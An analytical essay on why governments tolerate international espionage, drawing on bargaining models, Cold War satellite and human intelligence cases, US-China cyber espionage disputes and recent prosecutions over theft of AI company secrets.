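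A country that wants to hide a programme might try to disrupt the spying. In *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) add this option and assume that only the stronger country knows how good its intelligence is. They find that better jamming technology leaves the weaker country worse off, because its rival trusts reports of innocence less and attacks more readily. The weaker country would therefore do better if it could credibly promise not to interfere.

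In the model, more accurate spying never hurts the spying country and sometimes helps the target too. In particular, a country without a bomb wants its rival's spies to be as accurate as possible. This nearly explains why a state might tolerate espionage, but a promise to leave spies alone wouldn't be credible, because a country that later decided to build a bomb would want to break it.

The outcome also depends on how good the target thinks its rival's spies are. A country that thinks it is being watched closely will seldom risk building a bomb, so a rival with mediocre spies can benefit from a reputation for good ones. Biran and colleagues find that the target can also benefit from overestimating its rival's spies, because its caution may persuade the rival not to attack.

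### What if the rival doesn't know what the spy has learned?

Spying usually gives a government knowledge that its rival doesn't know it has. In the first worked example, B's ignorance of what A knows makes no difference, because B only has to choose between accepting A's demand and fighting a war. But if B moved first, a weak B might mobilise its army as a bluff, unaware that A already knew it was weak. A would refuse to give way, and by then B might find it too humiliating to back down.

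Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the bluffing case, both governments know that B is weak, but this isn't common knowledge. *What the Enemy Knows* (Chadefaux 2018) examines how a lack of common knowledge can make war rational. Its online supplement extends the model to repeated dealings and to communication between the two states. It shows that one version, in which they deal with each other twice and B could be any of infinitely many types, has no peaceful equilibrium. The paper is about what rivals know about each other's knowledge, so the result doesn't show how often espionage causes or solves the problem.

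A newer model, in *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), shows how doubts about what a rival knows can lead to war. A state can pay to secretly learn its own strength, perhaps through weapons tests or military exercises, before its rival makes a final offer. If learning is too expensive, the state stays ignorant and accepts an offer that reflects this. If learning is cheap, the rival can assume the state knows its strength and adjust the offer.

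The risk of war is highest when learning has a moderate cost and the rival can't tell whether the state has learned anything. The rival may then make an offer meant for an informed state, which an uninformed one rejects. Learning can also prevent a war, since a state that discovers it is weak may accept an offer it would otherwise have refused. Gibilisco and colleagues don't model spying on a rival, but a state that gets a spy's report on its rival's forces also learns how it would do in a war. Secret espionage might therefore leave the rival similarly unsure of what the state knows.

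Secrecy and knowledge may both help keep the peace, but they can conflict. Secrecy can help governments avoid a confrontation once they have caught a spy. But A's spying can deter B from starting a weapons programme only if B expects A to find out. To deter B, A has to reveal something about what it can detect, which may help B hide. Satellites are probably better suited to deterrence than human agents, because a government can let its rival know that it has cameras overhead without exposing anyone.

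### Would a government want its rival to have good spies?

Even when spying makes war less likely, the state being spied on may have no reason to tolerate it. In the bargaining example, B never gains from A's knowledge, and a weak B can lose a great deal. In other situations, B has most to gain from being spied on when it has no dangerous secret but A strongly suspects one. Inspectors could also reassure A, but B would have to let them in publicly and might reveal its weakness to other enemies. A spy could provide the same reassurance without B having to admit anything.

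Even an innocent government has to hunt foreign spies all the time. They might steal secrets unrelated to the suspected weapon or help their own side plan an attack. And if a government hunted spies only when it had something to hide, the hunt would reveal that it was hiding something. An innocent government may therefore jail the spies it catches but see little reason to punish the government that sent them.

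## In practice, has spying reduced fear between rivals?

Reconnaissance satellites provide the best evidence that spying can calm a rival. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Nikita Khrushchev encouraged belief in this "missile gap" by boasting about Soviet missiles. Washington couldn't easily check, because most of the important sites were deep inside a country that kept even basic facts about itself secret.

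Corona, the first American photographic satellite, dropped its film in a capsule that an aeroplane caught over the Pacific. The first film came back on 19 August 1960, the day a Soviet court sentenced the U-2 pilot Gary Powers. *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, says that this mission returned more film than the whole U-2 programme had until then.

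In 1959 and 1960, American estimates of the Soviet Union's operational ICBMs ran as high as 300, according to Steury (2007), in *A Tribute to the People of the Air Force Satellite Control Facility*. Pictures from the Corona satellites lowered the estimate to 25, and within another year it was four. Steury wrote for the agency that ran the satellites, but The American Prospect (1994) also reports an estimate of four missiles, all on low alert at one test site.

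In March 1967, in remarks in Tennessee that he asked not to have quoted, Lyndon Johnson said that satellites "let me know how many missiles the enemy has", according to a National Reconnaissance Office document. He added that earlier guesses had been far off, and that the United States had built things it didn't need and had harboured unnecessary fears.

Johnson was defending the cost of the space programme, so he had a reason to praise the satellites. And the better information didn't stop the arms race. Washington learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

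The pictures that reassured Washington were bad news for Moscow. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, just as a weak state in bargaining models loses the ability to bluff when its rival discovers its weakness. Many historians think this helped persuade him to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union had good reason to want its weakness kept secret. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, sketched a surprise attack on the small Soviet nuclear force, though Kennedy didn't pursue the idea.

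### How did Moscow come to accept satellites?

The Soviet Union at first tried to have satellite spying condemned. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) records that the Soviet Union presented a draft declaration on the use of space on 10 September 1962. One clause called the collection of intelligence by satellite "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". Yet six weeks earlier the Soviet Union had launched its first operational photographic satellite.

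The clause was still in the Soviet proposal in April 1963, according to *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Under a separate Soviet draft on rescuing astronauts, countries were not to return a spacecraft if they found spying equipment on it. That December, Moscow gave up the clause to get a compromise declaration, which the General Assembly passed unanimously.

This wasn't yet acceptance, because Soviet-bloc delegates then tried to get the same result through vaguer language. Hand (1965), an air force lawyer with the American delegation, describes the attempt in *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee*. The bloc wanted the duty to return astronauts and spacecraft to cover only launches that complied with the 1963 declaration, and it maintained that spying from space did not comply. Hungary's delegate said that astronauts on missions that were not peaceful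 were "nothing more than soldiers or spies".

Hand feared that Moscow would lead a successful campaign in the United Nations against observation satellites, with support from neutral countries that wanted to keep all military activity out of space. He complained that the United States was in the awkward position of defending its "right to peek". But no such campaign succeeded, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 didn't ban reconnaissance.

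In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Both agreements forbade interfering with these means or deliberately hiding things from them. This went well beyond tolerance, because each government had consented in writing to a kind of observation that Moscow had wanted to outlaw ten years earlier.

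The consent covered only checking these agreements, and the texts never used the word "satellite". Secrecy still mattered to both sides, and the United States didn't officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. One secret National Reconnaissance Office paper suggested that the Soviet Union's "tacit acceptance" might be a lure to get Washington to speak openly about its satellites, after which other countries might attack the practice.

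Several things probably changed Moscow's mind. It had satellites of its own to protect, so reciprocity may explain a good deal. It also wanted limits on American missiles, which Washington would hardly have accepted without a way to count Soviet ones. And by 1972 the Soviet Union had built so many missiles that American satellites no longer exposed an embarrassing weakness. Moscow's lack of a better option explains less, because it had successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1968.

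An essay in Engelsberg Ideas instead emphasises politics, arguing that governments can live with technical spying when relations are predictable but see it as sinister when relations sour. The dates fit, since Moscow dropped its clause in the calmer months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the 1972 agreements during détente. But neither side attacked the other's satellites when relations collapsed again in the early 1980s, so by then the arrangement no longer seemed to depend on good relations.

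Even after accepting surveillance, both sides still wanted to hide some things from each other. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the Soviet Union targeted American defence contractors in the late 1970s for secrets that would help it hide from surveillance. In 1978 a former junior CIA officer, William Kampiles, sold Moscow the manual for America's newest spy satellite. By helping a country hide from satellites, human spies can make those satellites less useful for keeping the peace.

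Satellites could also reveal a violation without ending the agreement. In 1983 they detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. The United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and the Soviets denied it for years before admitting the violation in 1989 and agreeing to dismantle the radar. The discovery increased American suspicion, but the treaty survived and the discovery eventually helped enforce it.

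### Does the argument extend to human spies?

Many people who defend spying as a source of peace have treaties like these in mind. Baker (2003) makes this argument most fully in *Tolerance of International Espionage*. He starts from functionalism, a theory that states build peace by cooperating on practical problems, and argues that spying makes such cooperation less risky.

Before a negotiation, a government may refuse to talk because it suspects the other side is hiding something. Spies can settle the suspicion, or show what the other side wants. After an agreement, spies can check whether the other side is keeping it, which is useful because a state can hide evidence before a scheduled inspection and falsify the records it hands over. Baker also thinks spying makes some treaties politically possible. If a country's legislators won't accept strict inspections, its rival might still sign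 a treaty with weak ones because the rival can check compliance in secret.

Baker doesn't count satellites as espionage because he uses the definition that requires a person who deceives others. His case is about what spies and eavesdroppers can add to satellites, which can't see inside a closed building or reveal what a foreign leader intends. In 1998, India was able to hide its preparations for a nuclear test because it knew when American satellites would pass overhead. In Cuba in 1962, CIA agents reported missile parts coming off Soviet ships, and then a U-2 photographed the missile sites. An informant in the Soviet military had already supplied drawings of similar sites in Russia.

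These examples show that human spies can learn things satellites can't. But a spy who can confirm that no attack is coming can also steal war plans or weapon designs. A government could not safely authorise him to collect only reassuring information.

Permission would also make human spies less useful. The Soviet Union could not hide a missile field even if it knew exactly when an American satellite was overhead, but if it had known which of its officers was reporting to the CIA, it could have fed him lies. No major arms-control treaty protects human spies the way the 1972 agreements protected satellites.

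Baker also claims too much when he says that states are unlikely to make security agreements unless they can monitor each other covertly. By his own account, the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests relied on seismic stations and aircraft outside Soviet territory. The United States also had spies, but he doesn't show that it would have refused to sign without them.

His North Korean example is weaker still. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in 1994, but in 2002 it emerged that the country had been cheating. Baker suggests that good espionage could have revealed this years earlier, when a peaceful solution was still possible. But American intelligence had found evidence of a secret uranium programme, and the crisis began when American diplomats confronted North Korea with it. The 1994 deal collapsed within months. Earlier discovery might have helped, but exposing cheating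 can also end the cooperation that spying is supposed to support.

### What did the spies report in 1983?

The best-known claims that human spies calmed a superpower are about the autumn of 1983. Two years earlier Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had ordered a worldwide watch for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers in Western capitals had to look for clues such as lights on late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks.

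By 1983 Andropov was the Soviet leader, and relations were dreadful. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In early November it held Able Archer 83, an exercise to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

Rainer Rupp, an economist at NATO headquarters in Brussels, had secretly worked for East Germany since the 1970s. He later said he had told his handlers that NATO was not preparing to attack. East Germany shared such intelligence with Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, told his handlers about RYAN and warned that some people in Moscow really feared a Western attack.

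Rupp could calm Soviet leaders by reporting that the West had no plan to attack. Gordievsky could help Western leaders see that their own words and exercises might be frightening Moscow, which they needed to know to avoid provoking it.

### Did this calm anyone?

The Washington Post's *Five myths about espionage* supports the general claim about NATO, saying that Soviet leaders learned from their many spies there and in the West German government that Western forces weren't preparing to attack. But it doesn't show that any report changed a Soviet decision in November 1983. The story that Rupp helped prevent a war comes mainly from Rupp and his former colleagues in East German intelligence, who had an obvious reason to present their work as a service to peace.

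Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. In 1990 a panel of US presidential advisers concluded that the Soviet war scare had been real, and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had not seriously expected an attack during Able Archer. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts had also doubted that Soviet leaders saw any real danger of imminent war. If Miles is right, Rupp told Soviet leaders something they already believed.

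Gordievsky's influence is easier to trace. Britain passed his warnings to Washington, and Margaret Thatcher took them seriously. On 18 November Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech, but he had other reasons to change his tone, including an approaching election and his horror of nuclear war. Gordievsky probably helped change how some Western leaders saw Moscow, but nobody can say how much he changed policy.

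RYAN shows how spying can feed fear. Gordievsky said KGB officers in London thought the danger was exaggerated, but reported alarming signs because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters then had more reports to justify its alarm. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, recalled this work as a waste of time, though he carried out his orders.

An original example with invented numbers shows why such reports are dangerous. Suppose headquarters puts the chance of an attack at 1%, and officers would send an alarming report 95% of the time if an attack were coming. If they would send one only 10% of the time when no attack was coming, a report should raise the estimate to about 9%. But if they would send one 90% of the time even then, to please headquarters, a report should raise it only to about 1.1%. If headquarters didn't realise that its own demands had shaped the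 reports, it would still put the chance at about 9%, roughly eight times too high.

It is unclear how many Soviet leaders believed the reports. Moscow had agents inside NATO who could read the alliance's documents, but it still had officers counting lit windows. A government with good sources may still use bad ones, particularly when its leaders have already decided what they are looking for.

### When did good intelligence lead to an attack?

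Accurate intelligence doesn't always make peace more likely, even when leaders believe it. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas gives the example of the 1967 Six-Day War, which Israel launched partly because it had excellent intelligence on Arab armies. The essay points out that such an advantage may not last, which tempts a government to use it quickly.

Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor is a clearer example. American satellites had photographed a large building in Syria's eastern desert, but analysts weren't sure what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the inside, reportedly by copying files from a Syrian nuclear official's computer in Vienna. They showed a nearly finished reactor much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium for bombs. Baker says satellites can't provide this kind of information.

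The photographs made the danger look so great that Israel clearly preferred attacking to waiting. Israel also wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later might have spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

The United States had seen the same evidence, but President George W. Bush wanted to expose the reactor and press Syria to give it up. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. A Syrian bomb would have put a nuclear threat on Israel's border, so the intelligence alone can't explain Israel's attack.

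Libya shows that exposing a weapons programme can also end in a deal. In October 2003 Italy seized nuclear components bound for Libya after Britain and the United States shared intelligence with it, which Baker cites as an example of such sharing between allies. Libya was already in secret talks with both countries, and it gave up its weapons programmes that December. It could still trade the programme for better relations, but Syria never received the offer Bush had wanted to make.

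### What separates the calming cases from the dangerous ones?

The cases differ in what the spying government learned, whether it believed the information, and whether the other state knew that somebody was watching.

| Case | What the spying government learned | Did it believe this? | Did the watched state know? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona, 1960–61 | The Soviet Union had few ICBMs | Yes | It probably suspected | Reassured Washington but exposed Soviet weakness |
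| Satellites after 1972 | How far each side was keeping the agreements | Mostly | Yes | Made arms control possible, though suspicion continued |
| Rupp, 1983 | NATO wasn't planning an attack | Unclear | No | May have reassured Moscow |
| Gordievsky, 1983 | Moscow feared an attack | In part | No | Probably encouraged Western caution |
| RYAN's embassy reports | Supposed signs of an attack | Unclear | Britain did, through Gordievsky | Fed Soviet alarm |
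| Syria, 2007 | A reactor was nearly finished | Yes | Apparently not | Israel attacked |

The effect of spying on fear seems to depend mostly on what the spies found. Learning that a rival was weaker or more frightened than expected usually calmed fears, while discovering a hidden weapon led to a crisis, a deal or an attack. Even reassuring news could be dangerous, since evidence of Soviet weakness in 1961 also made a surprise attack on the Soviet Union look more feasible. Such news also had little effect on governments that preferred not to believe it.

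Whether the watched state knows about the spying also matters, as it does in the models of secret arming. After 1972, each superpower built its missile forces knowing that the other would count them. Syria built its reactor believing that nobody could see inside, and might never have started if it had known otherwise.

These cases can't show how often spying reassures anyone, because people remember the dramatic ones. When a government reads a report with nothing alarming in it and takes no action, it leaves historians little evidence, so routine reassurance may be much more common than the known cases suggest.

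These cases do show why reassurance is a poor explanation for how states treat human spies. NATO didn't know about Rupp in 1983, so it can't have tolerated him for the sake of calming Moscow. Germany caught him after the Cold War, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. After Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985, a Soviet court sentenced him to death in his absence. Britain expelled 31 Soviet citizens whom he had helped to identify as spies, and Moscow expelled 31 Britons in return. Thatcher and Mikhail Gorbachev continued to work closely together, but there is no sign that either did so out of gratitude for the other's spies.

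## Where does tolerance stop, and what does that say about its causes?

Governments may also tolerate espionage simply because they have no better option. They can't stop it, punishing the sponsor would do them more harm than good, and they usually want other things from the sponsor, such as trade. This could explain why a government tolerates espionage even when it has no spies of its own to protect, no secret to keep and nothing to gain from a well-informed rival.

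An original example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose ending the spying would be worth S to the victim, and retaliation has a probability p of ending it. Retaliation would also win approval at home worth a, but would cost r in lost trade and counter-retaliation. It therefore pays if:

pS + a > r

If S = 10, p = 0.1, a = 1 and r = 3, retaliation brings the victim an average benefit of 2 and a loss of 3, so the victim tolerates the spying. If p rose to 0.4, the average benefit would be 5 and the victim would retaliate. But if the sponsor could also cut off materials that the victim's factories needed, r might rise to 8, and the victim would tolerate the spying again.

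Punishment probably has almost no chance of stopping or undoing most espionage. Few governments would stop spying on a dangerous rival because of sanctions, and sanctions can't take back information that a spy has already learned.

### Does Washington hold back even after attacks?

Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, studied weak American responses to cyberattacks that destroyed data, disrupted services or interfered in elections. She excluded espionage, so her study is only indirect evidence about why states tolerate it. But governments treat spying as a normal part of international relations, and they don't treat these attacks that way. If the United States holds back even after such attacks, restraint doesn't require an understanding between governments.

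In June 2017 NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The United States blamed Russia eight months later and promised consequences. It then sanctioned five organisations and 19 people, but those sanctions were also for election interference and other hacks, and it had already punished many of the same targets.

From 2011 to 2013, Iranian hackers repeatedly overwhelmed the websites of American banks. James Clapper recalled that the first instinct was to attack back. But American officials worried that even breaking into the Iranian servers to stop the attacks might provoke something worse. They had similar fears in 2016, when they considered sanctions that could "crater" the Russian economy and settled for much milder ones. A senior official said afterwards, "I feel like we sort of choked."

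Kaminska attributes this caution to uncertainty. A government might blame the wrong state, its malware might spread to bystanders or back to its own networks, and the other side might misread a limited response as the start of something bigger. She thinks these worries affect the United States especially strongly because it is a "risk society", a sociologists' term for a society preoccupied with the hazards of its own technology.

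That cultural claim is the least convincing part of the argument. The United States depends on vulnerable networks, which would make a government cautious whatever its culture. Kaminska contrasts the United States with Iran, which American intelligence believed had retaliated for cyberattacks on its nuclear and oil industries. But Iran also had less to lose.

Officials may have overestimated the danger of escalation. A Cato Institute paper using data from 2000 to 2016 found that cyberattacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. If that is right, retaliating was safer than officials feared, but it also did less to deter attacks than its supporters hoped.

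### Did Washington spare Chinese spies to protect a trade truce?

In the Salt Typhoon campaign, Chinese hackers spent years breaking into telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere. They reportedly got into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on one company linked to the campaign (*Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025).

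That December, the Financial Times reported that the new administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, in order to protect a trade truce. Under the truce, Washington would not impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing would hold off on export licensing rules for rare earths (Malay Mail, *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal*, 2025). Manufacturers need these minerals for magnets and electronics, so the threat of licensing rules gave Beijing powerful leverage.

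The report relied on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the White House had not responded, according to Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. The Treasury declined to comment, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). An American official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", which neither confirmed nor denied the story.

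If the story is true, it is good evidence that tolerance depends partly on how much a state would lose by retaliating. The hacking was the same, but the United States now stood to lose more by punishing the ministry. The change of president complicates the comparison, and Trump's later remarks about mutual spying suggest that he may have seen the hacking as fair play. But his administration had reportedly planned the sanctions anyway, so a belief that everyone spies was not enough to prevent them.

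The decision may also have been temporary. Matt Pearl, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that earlier administrations had often softened their stance on China during economic talks. He added that the government could still indict hackers, restrict visas or respond with its own cyber operations.

### What does each explanation predict?

The four explanations make different predictions about where tolerance should stop:

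| Explanation | Which sponsors do victims tolerate? | What do they tolerate? | What if a case becomes public? | What if one side gains far more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state spies | Those that could punish the victim's own spies | The kinds of spying the victim does itself | Little changes | The losing side stops tolerating it |
| Secrecy | Those that also keep quiet | Whatever both sides can hide | The response hardens | Nothing, while it stays secret |
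| Knowledge reduces fear | Rivals that might attack out of fear | Informing espionage, but not transferring espionage | Little changes | Tolerance ends if the thief grows stronger |
| No better option | Those that are costly to punish | Anything that costs less to endure than to punish | The response hardens if voters demand it | The victim acts if it has an affordable way to do so |

Some facts fit almost all of these explanations. For example, violence and political interference cause more trouble between governments than spying does, and none of the explanations implies that states should tolerate either, or tolerate break-ins at power companies in preparation for sabotage.

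The last explanation is the hardest to refute because whenever a government doesn't retaliate, anyone can say afterwards that retaliating would have hurt it too much. The same claim can explain away even Taylor's finding that strong victims were no more likely than weak ones to punish a sponsor. A fair test therefore needs a risk that outsiders can see beforehand, such as the threat to rare-earth supplies.

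Commercial espionage is another test, because the victim and the sponsor stay the same while the kind of spying changes. The United States has tolerated a great deal of Chinese espionage, but it has demanded that China stop stealing secrets for Chinese companies.

### Why did the United States indict five Chinese officers?

On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five officers from Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with hacking, the first time it had charged state employees with this kind of spying. Attorney General Eric Holder accepted that "all nations are involved in intelligence gathering", according to eWEEK's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*. He objected that China had used intelligence tools for commercial advantage.

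The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists five companies and a steelworkers' union among the victims. In 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, one officer allegedly stole its pipe designs and emails in which its executives discussed their dealings with that company. Another officer allegedly stole thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including details of its costs and its lawyers' advice in a trade dispute. A third did programming work for a state-owned steel company, including building a secret database of information about its industry.

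No court has tested these allegations, because the officers remained out of reach. A trial might also have been awkward for the US government. Goldsmith thought proving the charges would reveal a lot about how the United States spied on China.

China responded to the first US hacking charges by summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). *The Chinese hacking indictments*, a commentary listed by the Benton Institute, warned that other countries might now indict American military personnel in the same way. Despite this fear of reciprocity, the Justice Department had brought or unsealed 23 more sets of charges over foreign hacking and online influence operations by 2020, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020).

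Washington also threatened China with a more expensive penalty, economic sanctions. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and those who benefited from their thefts. The week before Xi Jinping's visit that September, Obama told business leaders he was preparing measures to show that this was more than "us being mildly upset".

On 25 September the two presidents announced their agreement. Obama claimed that his government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He said neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but he kept the option of sanctions.

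### Is the American distinction fair?

China didn't openly defend stealing for its companies. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that Beijing publicly denied the hacking, even as American officials thought it was beginning to take their complaints seriously. But after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American spying, an editorial in a state-run newspaper, quoted in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), accused the United States of hypocrisy.

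That accusation has a good argument behind it. American companies lead the world in many industries, so Washington gives up little when it promises not to steal for them. China has more to gain from copying and owns many of the companies that would benefit. A government that sees catching up economically as part of its security may consider a foreign manufacturer as legitimate a target as a foreign ministry. A rule that permits spying for governments but forbids it for companies therefore suits the United States much better than China.

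The United States also spies on foreign companies. Snowden's files showed that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, and that Canada had broken into Brazil's ministry of mines and energy. According to Taylor, Dilma Rousseff suggested this was industrial espionage, since Canadian companies had invested heavily in Brazilian mining. Washington says it doesn't pass such secrets to American companies, but outsiders can't easily check this. American companies might still benefit if the intelligence helped their government negotiate a better trade deal.

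But the distinction is meaningful. A government that reads an oil company's emails to predict energy policy may not harm the company directly, but a competitor that gets its drilling data could win contracts from it. The indictment fits this reasoning, since stolen legal advice could hurt SolarWorld in a trade dispute even if nobody copied its solar panels. The offence therefore doesn't require transferring a rival's technology.

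A line that depends on who receives the information is hard to enforce. The formal pledge forbade theft only when the intent was to provide a competitive advantage. The word "knowingly" also let Beijing deny responsibility for hackers it could claim not to control. Xi's own statement, as interpreted at the news conference, was broader in one way, because he promised not to support online theft of intellectual property and didn't mention commercial advantage. If the Chinese government stole an engine design for its air force and a state-owned manufacturer then used it, each side could plausibly defend its own reading of the pledge.

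### Did the hacking stop?

FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or supporting its interests. It counted more than 70 successful intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mainly through its customers and investigations. But a security company has little reason to exaggerate a fall in hacking, and MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* says that intelligence officials quietly agreed.

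The decline began more than a year before the pledge. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016) gives most of the credit to Xi's reforms. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. By exposing the hackers, the United States may have revealed things to Xi about his own side that he didn't know. Goldsmith considers this closer to cooperation than coercion.

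American pressure may have contributed more to the decline than he allows. According to Goldsmith, the monthly count had fallen below 10 by the autumn of 2015. If so, nearly half of the decline came after July 2015, around the time Obama was threatening sanctions and Xi made the pledge. Xi's reforms were continuing then too, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

Some of the hacking also changed form. FireEye still found 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. *Attribution by indictment* cites a 2015 Washington Post report that China had moved commercial hacking from its military to a civilian agency. If the civilian hackers were better at hiding, part of the apparent decline may reflect hacking that went undetected. A FireEye analyst quoted in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) thought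 China was "recalculating" how to use its hackers.

The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese nationals over a 12-year hacking campaign against companies in a dozen countries. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) judged in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that the prosecutions had failed. In 2019 officials said the theft had not stopped, according to WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?*. In 2020 Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* found little sign of a meaningful reduction. These were general judgements rather than counts like FireEye's, so it is unclear whether commercial hacking returned to its early 2014 level.

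### Which explanations fit commercial espionage?

The idea that knowledge reduces fear explains the pledge poorly. It implies that Washington should object most to thefts that make China stronger. But the pledge was about competitive advantage for companies, so it protects a solar company's legal advice, while it doesn't clearly protect the design of a fighter plane that China wants for its air force. In August 2014 the United States charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and he later pleaded guilty. Stealing such designs could shift the military balance far more than stealing SolarWorld's cost data.

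The evidence on secrecy is mixed. In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, publicly accused Unit 61398 of stealing from companies. FireEye thinks such reports gave Washington political support for confronting China, as the secrecy explanation predicts. But the theft of American personnel records also became public, and Clapper still treated it as ordinary espionage, so publicity can't explain why only commercial theft led to a pledge. Deniability may have helped the two governments reach that pledge, since Xi could promise future good behaviour without admitting to past hacking.

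Reciprocity is consistent with Washington's decision to ask China to give up commercial espionage but not ordinary espionage. By its own account, the United States gained nothing from commercial espionage, so it had no spying of that kind to protect by tolerating China's. It did have a great deal of ordinary espionage to protect.

But the explanation from cost predicts the same limit. China could stop stealing for its steel companies far more easily than it could stop watching the American military, so *p* in the worked example is higher for commercial espionage. American companies were also demanding action, which raised *a*. A government that cared only about gains and losses might have confronted China over the same spying, even if it had no spies of its own.

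Two later developments somewhat support the view that states tolerate espionage when punishing it could hurt them. If China broke its pledge not to steal secrets for its companies, the United States couldn't easily respond in kind, because it would have had to start stealing for its own. It had to rely on threats such as sanctions. When the theft continued, it mostly charged more individuals, although it also cited hacking among several complaints about Chinese trade practices when it imposed tariffs from 2018. In 2025 it reportedly dropped a planned punishment when China could threaten its supply of rare earths.

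This still doesn't rule out reciprocity, because Salt Typhoon was the kind of espionage the United States does itself. A better test would be a case where the victim does the same kind of spying as the sponsor and could punish the sponsor with little harm to itself and a good chance of making the spying stop. If the victim held back, reciprocity would be the more likely reason. Commercial espionage between the United States and China can't serve as this test, because only one side accepts that there is anything to forbid and neither admits to having done it.

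## How have governments responded to spying on AI companies?

No one has publicly proved that a foreign government was behind any of the best-known thefts from AI companies up to December 2026. Such thefts would otherwise be a good test of how far states tolerate espionage, because American officials often describe AI as decisive for national power.

| Case | Status | Link to a foreign government |
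|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, formerly of Google | Convictions for stealing trade secrets stand; a judge overturned those for economic espionage, and prosecutors are appealing | Not proved |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI | Charged over a hidden recorder; he pleads not guilty | Not charged |
| Alice Huang, a businesswoman linked to Nvidia's former chief executive | Nobody charged | Some US officials suspect one; Beijing denies it |
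| Chinese companies that allegedly copied American models | Accusations by the US government | Disputed |

### Who was Linwei Ding stealing for?

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his own cloud account, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

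On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official said he had stolen "on behalf of China's government". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

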